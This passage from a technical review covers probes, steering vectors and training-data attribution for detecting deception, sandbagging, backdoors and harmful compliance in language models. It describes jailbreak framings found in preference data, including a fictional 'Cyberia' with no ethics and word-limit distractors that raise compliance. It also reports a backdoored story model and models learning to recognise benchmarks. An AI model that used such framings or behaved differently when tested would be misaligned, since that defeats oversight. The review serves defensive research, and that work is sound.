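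A probe sometimes learns the wrong direction even though the activations contain the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target data but restricted to 100 directions taken from the role-playing data scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

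Trait directions are vulnerable in the same way, because researchers extract them from one set of contrasts and apply them to a dataset about something else. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that the pair of instructions used to contrast honest and deceptive responses explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. A low projection on a "deception" direction may therefore reflect the choice of instructions as much as the dataset.

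### From decoding to use

A model can contain information it doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. In another experiment he reviews, Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for grammatical properties and deleted each direction the probes found. Some properties that were easy to decode mattered little to the model's word predictions. But Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's subject-verb agreement on test sentences by adjusting its activations with a probe's gradients, so probes sometimes find information the model uses.

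Newer experiments make the same separation among SAE features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features important to both the probe and the answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. With 16 shared features removed, 86 of 800 answers changed from true to false and four changed the other way, so the flips didn't make the model honest.

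*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) found a sharper split for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to the probe's score cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token, while removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the score nearly the same. However, this tests only one token of behaviour, and recognising an insult might affect a later part of the answer. The split was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

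Models differ in how much they use the information that can be decoded from their activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode which category a concept belonged to in four models. But in Qwen3 14B, the model used for most of the MDF results, the directions used for decoding often had only a weak effect on the words the model produced.

A failed removal doesn't prove that the model ignores a property, because a copy may survive in another direction. Researchers need a positive control, which is a removal they know should work. In *PRISM*'s control on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests by 28.6 points. Removing the supposed faking direction did not lower it, although adding the same vector had changed behaviour. Likewise, an injection like MDF's can show that a vector can influence the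 answers, but not that the model normally relies on it.

The evidence about learning is more limited. Belinkov reports that Tamkin and colleagues found that the features probes decoded best were not always the ones that mattered in fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues found that models' predictions tended to follow properties that were easier to extract. How easily a property can be decoded may therefore hint at whether training will strengthen it, but confirming this requires training the model.

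### Controls for steering

Random vectors, one of the baselines for MDF, can themselves change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo's output towards and away from a category of content labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the category's share by 6.6 and 7.8 points. The real direction still had a clearly larger effect, with differences of +33.9 and −24.9 points at the highest strength, but a single random vector is a limited control. A better control would use several vectors of the same length as the one under test, including mean activations from unrelated datasets, since real activations may disturb a model differently from random numbers.

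**Variation between prompts.** In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was option A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when building the vectors. An average over questions hides these reversals, and a forecast based on variants of one question may not hold for other wordings.

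The layer matters too. On three of four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the steering vector had the wrong sign at most layers. MDF injects at every layer, so opposing effects from different layers could partly cancel.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Its steering score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in broken text.

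| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of two means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, so a direction that separates two kinds of text well may steer the model poorly when injected. A detector that used only word counts, not the model's activations, did almost as well, although Wu and colleagues note that this baseline relies on statistical quirks of text written by language models.

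A poor steering result can also come from a poor choice of vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose SAE features and tuned the steering strength for each one. Their features steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark, though prompting remained better.

**Coherence.** The loss of coherence that limits α in MDF also affects ordinary steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests. All 313 answers were coherent at α = 1, 63 at α = 3, and four at α = 5. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapsed sooner when steering induced a trait than when it suppressed one, and that declines in knowledge and fluency did not predict the collapse. Researchers therefore have to check the coherence of the steered answers directly. This matters when they use a reversed vector as a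 control, because the two signs may reduce coherence to different degrees.

### One city, several explanations

Suppose a frozen model names Chicago as its favourite city in 10% of its answers. A researcher injects the mean activation from a dataset written by a teacher model with a preference for Chicago. The dataset never mentions the city, but the rate rises to 24%. The table lists possible explanations for the rise, each with a control and invented results. The researcher rescales all the vectors to the same length.

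| Explanation | Vector to inject | Answers naming Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| (No injection) | None | 10% |
| General disruption: any strong push favours famous names | Random vectors and means of unrelated datasets | 12% |
| Style: the answers are short and cheerful | Mean of neutral answers to varied prompts, with the same length, format and tone | 16% |
| Topic: the answers dwell on lakes and architecture | Mean of answers on the same topics, in the same style, from a teacher with no favourite city | 21% |
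| The trait: a preference for Chicago | Mean of the Chicago-lover's answers | 24% |

With these numbers, disruption, style and topic could account for 11 of the 14 points. The remaining three are only a rough measure of the trait, because the effects of different vectors may not add up. A cleaner test would subtract the topic-matched mean from the Chicago mean and inject the difference. If injecting it raised the rate for Chicago but not for Boston or Seattle, and subtracting it lowered the rate for Chicago, the trait would be the best explanation.

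The rewriting experiment from the study of malicious prompts could also strengthen the style control. A language model could rephrase the Chicago-lover's answers without changing what they recommend. If the effect disappeared, it would have come from the original wording.

Matching on topic can remove a cause of what the student learns. The teacher may express its preference for Chicago by bringing up lakes and architecture, and a student may learn the preference through those topics. Fine-tuning a model on the topic-matched dataset would show whether this happens. If that model also came to prefer Chicago, topic would be part of the cause, and a forecast should depend on it.

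### Forecasting without a mechanism

A defender of MDF could reply that a team wanting to know whether training will make a model favour Chicago doesn't need to know why the injected mean predicts it. Accurate forecasts on new datasets would be useful even if the vector carries style and topic as well as the trait.

This is a good defence, and there are comparable predictors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples separated well along the steering vector. Someone could use these measurements to decide which behaviours to steer without knowing how the model produces them.

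But such a relationship needs testing on new cases, because a simple version of it can fail. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. This may not conflict with Braun's result, since the 2025 study used the size of the difference, while Braun's measure of separability also depends on how much the examples overlap.

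A fair test of MDF would fix the scaling coefficient, questions and threshold in advance, then forecast the results of many training runs, including some on datasets that have no effect and some on datasets that lower the rate. The forecasts would have to beat simple rules, such as predicting no change or the average change in earlier runs. The eight published preference cases don't meet this standard.

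The new datasets also have to differ from the old ones in topic, length and teacher. A forecast that depended on answers being short would work as long as every biased dataset had short answers, then fail on the first one that didn't. The controls can reveal this dependence before it causes a failure. A team also needs them to repair a dataset, since rewriting the style won't help if the topic caused the change.

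## Scoring single training examples and retraining to check

A trait direction can score every example in a dataset. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model should weaken the trait. This test needs no scaling coefficient. The offset b also matters less than in MDF, because it adds roughly the same amount to every score and so hardly affects the ranking.

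### Four half-flawed datasets

Kowal and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets, each half benign and half flawed. Three covered opinions, code and medical advice, and the fourth was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In one maths problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA for one pass, then had a language model score their answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

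Two of the four scores compared, the vector filter and the projection difference, need only activations. The other two, influence functions and Concept Influence, also need gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian. Influence functions target the loss on particular test answers, while Concept Influence targets the answers' projection on the trait direction.

To check a ranking, they removed examples from the top or bottom, retrained the model and judged it again. The datasets came with labels, so they could also count how many flawed examples each score found. But the labels don't record which flawed examples do more harm than others.

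Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make Qwen much more evil than training on the whole dataset. For the code data, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the whole dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples.

Part of this increase may come from separating flawed examples from unflawed ones. If half the dataset is flawed, the top 20% of a perfect ranking contains only flawed examples, which is twice their proportion in the full dataset. To test whether the ranking also picks out the worst flawed examples, researchers need a dataset in which every example is flawed.

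### Differences among flawed examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used such data in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, but scored it with gradients instead of activations. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained 12 times for each. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is.

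| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. The gap was wider when the researchers trained on only a tenth of the data. The rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. Flawed examples therefore differ in their effects, and a good ranking can distinguish among them as well as separate them from benign ones.

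In an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A score that is better at finding bad examples is not necessarily better at finding the ones that affect misalignment, which is a good reason to check scores by retraining.

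The ranking also depends on the model. Influence rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller. This supports scoring data with the model that will train on it.

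They don't know what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher. But selecting examples by a language model's ratings of such qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

### Where the cheap scores fail

In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, the vector filter and the projection difference worked well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as bad medical advice and extreme opinions resemble "evil". Both worked less well on the flawed maths, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient-based scores.

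The maths example suggests why. A wrong solution and a correct one are both about Natalia's clips, and neither reads as evil, so their activations should lie about equally far along an "evil" direction. The projection difference is more likely to tell them apart because it subtracts the activation on the model's own answer, which is usually correct. This removes much of what the two answers share, so more of what remains comes from the error. But an arithmetic error may still not shift activations in the evil direction, even if training on thousands of errors makes a model behave worse.

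This failure is a problem for forecasting hidden effects. A careful reader might catch a dataset that looks like the trait it will teach, so activations would be most valuable for data that doesn't, such as the flawed maths.

No score was best in every case. For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before training, with a sycophancy score of about 5, and subtracting the model's own response matters most when the model already shows the trait. On Llama, the vector filter worked well, and influence functions did worse than the scores based on a trait direction.

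### Time and agreement between the scores

Kowal and colleagues timed the scores on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Score | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13.5 days with Concept Influence. The gradient times exclude the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian.

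They also measured how well the scores agreed. The three that use a trait direction (vector filter, projection difference and Concept Influence) nearly always correlated more strongly with each other than vector filter and projection difference, which take less compute, did with influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions share the gradient calculation, but their correlations were only between 0.37 and 0.45, and even lower on the medical data. So whether a score targets a trait direction or particular answers greatly affects the ranking.

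In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen was asked about revenge and recommended buying a weapon, adding remarks about identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features they activated, then added up the influence of each group. The groups ranked highest by influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those ranked highest by Concept Influence concerned conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Removing whole groups also changed the evil score more when Concept Influence had chosen them.

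In a smaller experiment, they looked for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious text, such as repeated declarations of hatred, whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. To find features that the training had created, they used crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and here span several layers. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The best set of features had an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The search needed the backdoored model, so it can diagnose a backdoor after training but can't predict one beforehand.

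### Keeping the safest 5% of a real dataset

Kowal and colleagues also scored OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and annotated. About 2 to 3% of the conversations are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model without instruction training, on the English part of the collection. They measured harm with the evil score and capability with MTBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

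| Training data | Evil score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% according to the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The score that needed the least compute gave the best result of any method. When the model was trained on a twentieth of the data, selected with it, its capability improved as much as with all the data, while its harmfulness rose only a sixth as much.

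Most of the other 95% of the data can't have been harmful in any obvious sense, since so little of the collection is toxic. This data wasn't necessarily useless either, because MTBench measures only one kind of ability, and the base model may have needed only a few hundred good conversations to learn to answer like an assistant. After that, further examples would add little to its score whatever they contained.

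The lower harm also has two possible explanations. The vector filter may have removed the conversations that cause it, or the model may have drifted less because it trained on less data. Training on a random 5% would distinguish between these, but the paper discusses no such result. If a random 5% also scored 67 and 0.8, the ranking would have contributed nothing. Another test would be to remove only the 5% with the highest evil scores, which keeps the amount of training almost constant. If toxic conversations cause the harm, most of the increase in harm should then disappear.

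All the evil scores are also very low on a 100-point scale. The whole increase from training is 1.8 points, so a few high-scoring answers could account for much of it.

### Harmful compliance that nobody planted

Researchers built the flawed datasets above to cause misbehaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit. Xiao and Aranguri call such additions distractors because they concern the form of the answer and don't change how harmful the request is.

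To find the responsible preference pairs, they first generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which only the DPO model misbehaved, and only with a distractor. For each one, they ran both models' answers through the checkpoint from before DPO, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted:

h(prompt, answer after DPO) − h(prompt, answer before DPO).

Their probe is the average of these 150 differences, a trait direction built from the behaviour itself. They also represented each training pair as a difference, the activation on the chosen response minus the activation on the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. This score resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

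In the five top-ranked pairs, the prompt asks for something crude or explicit, often with detailed style instructions, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refuses. GPT-4o selected the chosen responses by grading several models' responses to each prompt, and it evidently treated such requests inconsistently.

Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and repeated DPO. This reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 real user prompts with distractors. Ranking the pairs with a language-model judge or with gradients gave smaller reductions, though both did better than the probe at the smallest number of pairs removed. Once the probe was built, scoring the dataset with it cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge.

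Switching the chosen and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, more than deleting pairs did. If the effects were purely linear, switching would have doubled the reduction, enough to eliminate the behaviour, because a switched pair pushes the model the opposite way while a deleted pair has no effect. The actual gain was much smaller. Switching also slightly lowered the model's maths score, and both interventions made it a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

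The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four of the 20 models that had generated the data. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, whereas dropping the top 30,000 removed 8%, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. The most effective choice of four models came from comparing each pair with the 150 differences separately and taking the highest similarity, rather than from the averaged probe, so averaging had apparently lost some information about which pairs mattered.

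Averaging over all 378,000 pairs would lose more information. When Xiao and Aranguri clustered random training pairs by their similarity to random test prompts, two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. The chosen responses complied in one cluster and refused in the other. These opposite effects would partly cancel in a dataset average, so the average could look harmless even though training made the model more compliant overall.

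Adding the probe to the model from before DPO made it comply with harmful requests that had a distractor, but barely changed its answers to the same requests without one. Adding the same vector can therefore affect some prompts and not others, perhaps because the distractor has already brought the model closer to complying. This weakens the theory section's objection that a constant vector predicts the same change for every prompt.

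### When removal does no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee first tested their methods on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores, and retrained OLMo 3 7B.

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
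|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The linear probe is in effect a vector filter. Rosser and Lee subtract the dataset's mean activation before projecting, but this shifts every score by the same amount and so doesn't change their ranking. The probe worked well here, as Kowal and colleagues' findings suggest it would when the data resemble the trait. The judge did even better, since risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading.

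They then took a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet had instruction training and fine-tuned it on 25,000 ordinary instruction examples. They studied seven of the resulting model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples most associated with it and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, this generally reduced the habit no more than removing random examples did. Removing the 10% of examples most associated with telling users that their feelings are valid did not reduce that habit at all, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained words like "your feelings are valid".

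Rosser and Lee suspect that the model, which had seen instruction-like data before fine-tuning, already had most of these habits, and that any training in answering like an assistant brings them out together. In support of this, training only on coding problems produced most of the same habits but did not increase refusals. When they added the examples their methods had linked to refusal to the coding data, the increase returned.

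This result counts against filtering but not necessarily against forecasting, because a dataset mean works best when every example contains a little of the signal.

Other groups have had similar trouble. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, and discusses seven possible reasons. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5% of examples selected by influence functions, or doubling their weight, had unstable effects and sometimes moved the behaviour the wrong way. Rewriting the responses in those examples moved it in the intended direction, and much further than rewriting random examples did. A ranking can therefore identify examples worth changing even when deleting them does little, which fits Xiao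 and Aranguri's greater success with switched labels.

### What each score needs before training

Retraining on different parts of a dataset, with the same training recipe and test questions, tests whether particular examples help cause a trait. If removing the top-ranked examples lowers the trait more than removing random ones, the top-ranked examples contributed to it. A correct forecast for a whole dataset does not show which examples contributed.

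But a high rank doesn't mean that training on the data will produce the behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on Kowal and colleagues' half-flawed code caused no misalignment, so a team that treated the top-ranked examples as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

Some of the more successful scores also come too late for a forecast:

| Score | What it needs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | Nothing |
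| Projection difference | Nothing |
| Influence functions, Concept Influence | Gradients and sample answers |
| Xiao and Aranguri's probe | Answers to the prompts used to build it |
| Rosser and Lee's activation change | Activations on the training data and test questions |

*STRIDE* (2026) learns small adjustments to a model's activations that imitate the effect of retraining on parts of the data, then uses them to estimate how much each training example contributed.

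Concept Influence did best on the flawed maths dataset, but it had the advantage of using answers in which the fine-tuned model had already misbehaved. Before training, a team could use only the two scores that need little compute, and these were weakest on that dataset.

Xiao and Aranguri's probe comes closer to being usable before training, because all its activations come from the model before DPO. A team could write compliant answers and refusals by hand and subtract one set's activations from the other's without training anything. But to reproduce the probe, the team would have to guess that a word limit makes the model comply. Xiao and Aranguri found suitable prompts by testing the trained model, and only 150 of the 8,000 they generated met their criteria.

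## Feature statistics of a real preference dataset

Goodfire, which published Xiao and Aranguri's work, has since released a method that starts from the data instead of a known behaviour and produces a list of behaviours to check. *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) runs a preference dataset through a frozen model, converts the activations into sparse-autoencoder features, and identifies which features appear more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Training on the dataset with DPO should make those features more common in the model's own answers.

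### The pairs in Dolci

The main test used Dolci, a set of 259,922 preference pairs that the institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 (2026) publishes every chosen and rejected response, the training recipes, and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can rerun the training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on number lists and steering vectors, describes where the pairs come from. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 or so are longer conversations.

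Using the same two models for half the data has a side effect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well someone could guess which response is the chosen one from a single irrelevant trait, such as the use of bullet points. If the larger model shows the trait in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₂, the accuracy of the guess is

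½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

If 80% of one model's responses and 40% of the other's contain bullet points, the guess would be right 70% of the time, regardless of how good the answers are. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because they have the same difference between the two models. If the larger model uses more bullet points in maths and fewer in coding, these differences may cancel in an average over the dataset, but a model in training can still learn both habits. This is a good reason to examine parts of a preference dataset separately.

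### From features to a forecast

The frozen model is Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning on Dolci's companion set of 2.15 million instruction examples and before DPO. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations at one layer. About 128 of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features are active at each token, and it accounts for 83% of the variance in the activations on Dolci's preference data.

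One idea is often spread over several features, so the researchers group features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 feature clusters. A feature counts as active in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens. For each preference pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster is the average of its features' scores. For example, if three of the ten features in a refusal cluster are active only in the rejected response and the other seven score 0, the pair's score for that cluster is −0.3.

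The pairs also need grouping, and grouping them by these scores would be circular, because a group selected for refusals in its rejected responses would show more refusals on the rejected side. The researchers therefore group pairs by the total feature activity in the two responses, which would stay the same if the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Two requests for graphic content can end up in the same group even if the chosen response refuses in one pair and complies in the other. After setting aside the 5% of pairs with the least feature activity, the researchers get 512 data clusters with a median size of 401 pairs.

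For each combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, they subtract the average score outside the data cluster from the average score inside it. They do this instead of comparing the inside average with zero because chosen responses may activate more features just because they are longer. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's models, a fifth of the unfiltered pairs had a chosen response at least 538 to 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, depending on the type of pair.

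Here is one cluster worked by hand, with invented counts. The feature cluster is a single feature that represents refusing, and the data cluster consists of requests for something harmful in the form of fiction.

| Invented counts | Inside the data cluster | Rest of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | 9,600 |
| Refusal feature only in the chosen response | 40 | 960 |
| Refusal feature only in the rejected response | 160 | 480 |
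| In both or neither | 200 | 8,160 |
| Average score | (40 − 160) / 400 = −0.30 | (960 − 480) / 9,600 = +0.05 |

The difference is −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35, so DPO is predicted to make the model refuse less when a harmful request is framed as fiction. The average over all 10,000 pairs is +0.036, which would have suggested slightly more refusing. Averaging over the whole dataset hides a cluster like this because the other pairs dilute it, as described in the theory section.

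The last step is a split-half check, in which the researchers divide the dataset into even and odd rows and repeat the calculation on each half. Suppose the even half of the cluster has 22 pairs with the feature only in the chosen response and 78 with it only in the rejected one, and the odd half has 18 and 82. The inside averages are then −0.28 and −0.32. If the outside average is +0.05 in both halves, the differences are −0.33 and −0.37, and the combination passes because they have the same sign.

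Agreement in sign is an easy test, because roughly half of the 417,000 or so combinations of clusters would agree by chance even if none had a real effect. The ranking is a stricter test. By default it uses the smaller of the two differences (0.33 in this example), which is large only if the effect is large in both halves. But comparing the halves can't correct a bias that affects the whole dataset, since both halves would share it.

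A second version of the method groups features that are active in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate a group most strongly, and compares the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs with those in the rest of the data. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing to give everyday advice, even though both would have more refusal features in their chosen responses.

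### Predicted and observed changes

To check the forecasts, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, ran the answers through the sparse autoencoder, and compared the change in each feature cluster with the change predicted from the dataset. R² was 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) for the forecast that starts from response features and 0.58 (a correlation of about 0.76) for the one that starts from prompts.

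These are correlations between two sets of feature measurements, and no person or language model scored any behaviour to produce them. Goodfire summarises the result as predicting "which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress", which goes further than the measurement because someone has to decide what a feature cluster means before linking it to a behaviour. GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the clusters from examples, and the researchers checked them by browsing, but the R² of 0.9 doesn't depend on whether those descriptions are correct.

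The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so a strong correlation partly just shows that DPO worked. A forecast that held for prompts unlike any in Dolci would be more surprising and more useful. The forecast could also be compared with one based on simple counts of words and formatting marks in the chosen and rejected responses. If the counts predicted the changes about as well, there would be less need for the autoencoder. Goodfire argues that features directly measure what training will teach, whereas having a language model read the data yields only a guess, but the validation doesn't compare the two methods.

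A correlation also doesn't show how large the changes will be. Under another learning rate, the real changes could all be twice or half as large, and the forecasts could still rank the feature clusters almost perfectly. The scores would need to be calibrated on earlier training runs, as MDF's scaling coefficient is.

Prediction is harder in the prompt version because its clusters often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. With batches of 128, one pass over Dolci takes about 2,030 training steps, and only about one step in eight would include a pair from such a cluster. The other 99.9% of the data may push the model's answers to the same prompts in another direction. The estimate is also noisier, because an average over 260 pairs has about 32 times the standard error of an average over the whole dataset if scores vary equally in both.

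The model's earlier training may have made the forecasts easier. The model had already been fine-tuned on Dolci's instruction data, which overlap with the preference data in subject and style, and the autoencoder learned its features from that fine-tuned model. DPO may therefore have mostly strengthened or weakened behaviors for which the model already had features. Forecasting could be harder for a dataset that teaches something new, or for one whose hidden signal does not appear in activations, as in Hadley and Gultepe's number lists.

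Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. It is building the method into Silico, a product it sells to companies that train models, and the announcement invites readers to sign up. Ai2 described the findings in September 2026 and quoted the researchers, but did not replicate the work.

### Unwanted lessons in Dolci

The clearest finding is about refusals. In some Dolci pairs, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complies, and the rejected response refuses. In one prompt, the user sets up a world called Cyberia, where ethics don't apply, and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer who sells a certain substance. After DPO, models answered harmful requests more often. For instance, when a user asked how a character in a thriller might have made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

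This agrees with Xiao and Aranguri's finding that DPO made OLMo 2 comply with some harmful requests. DPO also had a benefit that the safety scores don't measure, because some of the caution Llama 3.1 8B lost was unnecessary. In one test, the model complied with 88.8% of safe requests before DPO and 98.8% afterwards.

The prompt version led to four narrower findings, which the researchers tested on 100 prompts each:

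- **Invented links.** In response to requests for resources on sensitive subjects, such as stigma against unemployed people, the chosen responses often include web links. After DPO, the number of links that led nowhere rose from 37 to 412. The model was producing many more links overall, so this is a rise in the number of broken links and not necessarily in the proportion. Some working sites also reject automated requests, which could inflate both counts.
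- **Flattery about physics.** Some chosen responses tell the user that their confusion shows deep thinking, while the rejected ones go straight to the answer. The researchers wrote test questions with fake equations. GPT-5.5 rated how much the answers praised the user on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 1.32 to 2.18.
- **Fan fiction.** In a very specific genre, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses write the scene and the rejected ones decline. The average score for the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87.
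- **Recognising benchmarks.** Given a description of an AI benchmark with the name removed, the model identified it in 8% of cases before DPO and 25% afterwards. A model that recognises a test may behave differently on it.

The method's main advantage over MDF is that it finds behaviours few people would think to test for, such as the one involving dying fish. But the researchers describe these examples as some of the most interesting and egregious results. They don't report how many other highly ranked clusters they turned into tests or how many of those forecasts failed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

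### A planted trait

A dataset with a known flaw allows a cleaner test, so the researchers planted five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins, in separate versions of Dolci. For each trait, they took about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) and had GPT-4.1-mini write a new chosen response that showed the trait and a new rejected response that didn't. They also rewrote about 5% of the earlier instruction data, because otherwise the model didn't learn the trait under their usual DPO settings. The model trained on the goblin version mentioned goblins in about half its answers to benchmark questions on unrelated subjects.

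The researchers could prevent this by building a trait direction from example responses with and without goblins and using it to adjust the training in several ways described below. They already knew the trait, and the direction came from examples that GPT-4.1-mini had written to display it. The account of the experiment describes no blind search in which someone had to find the goblins in a ranked list of clusters. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the repairs and much weaker evidence for the forecasts, although Goodfire writes that its pipeline "identified" goblin mode and that this validates the method.

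Goblins are also an easy target, since a search for the word would find them, and 5% of the data is about 50 times the size of the clusters behind the narrower findings. In a better test, one team would plant a trait with no obvious keyword in 0.1% of the pairs, and another would look for it without knowing what it was.

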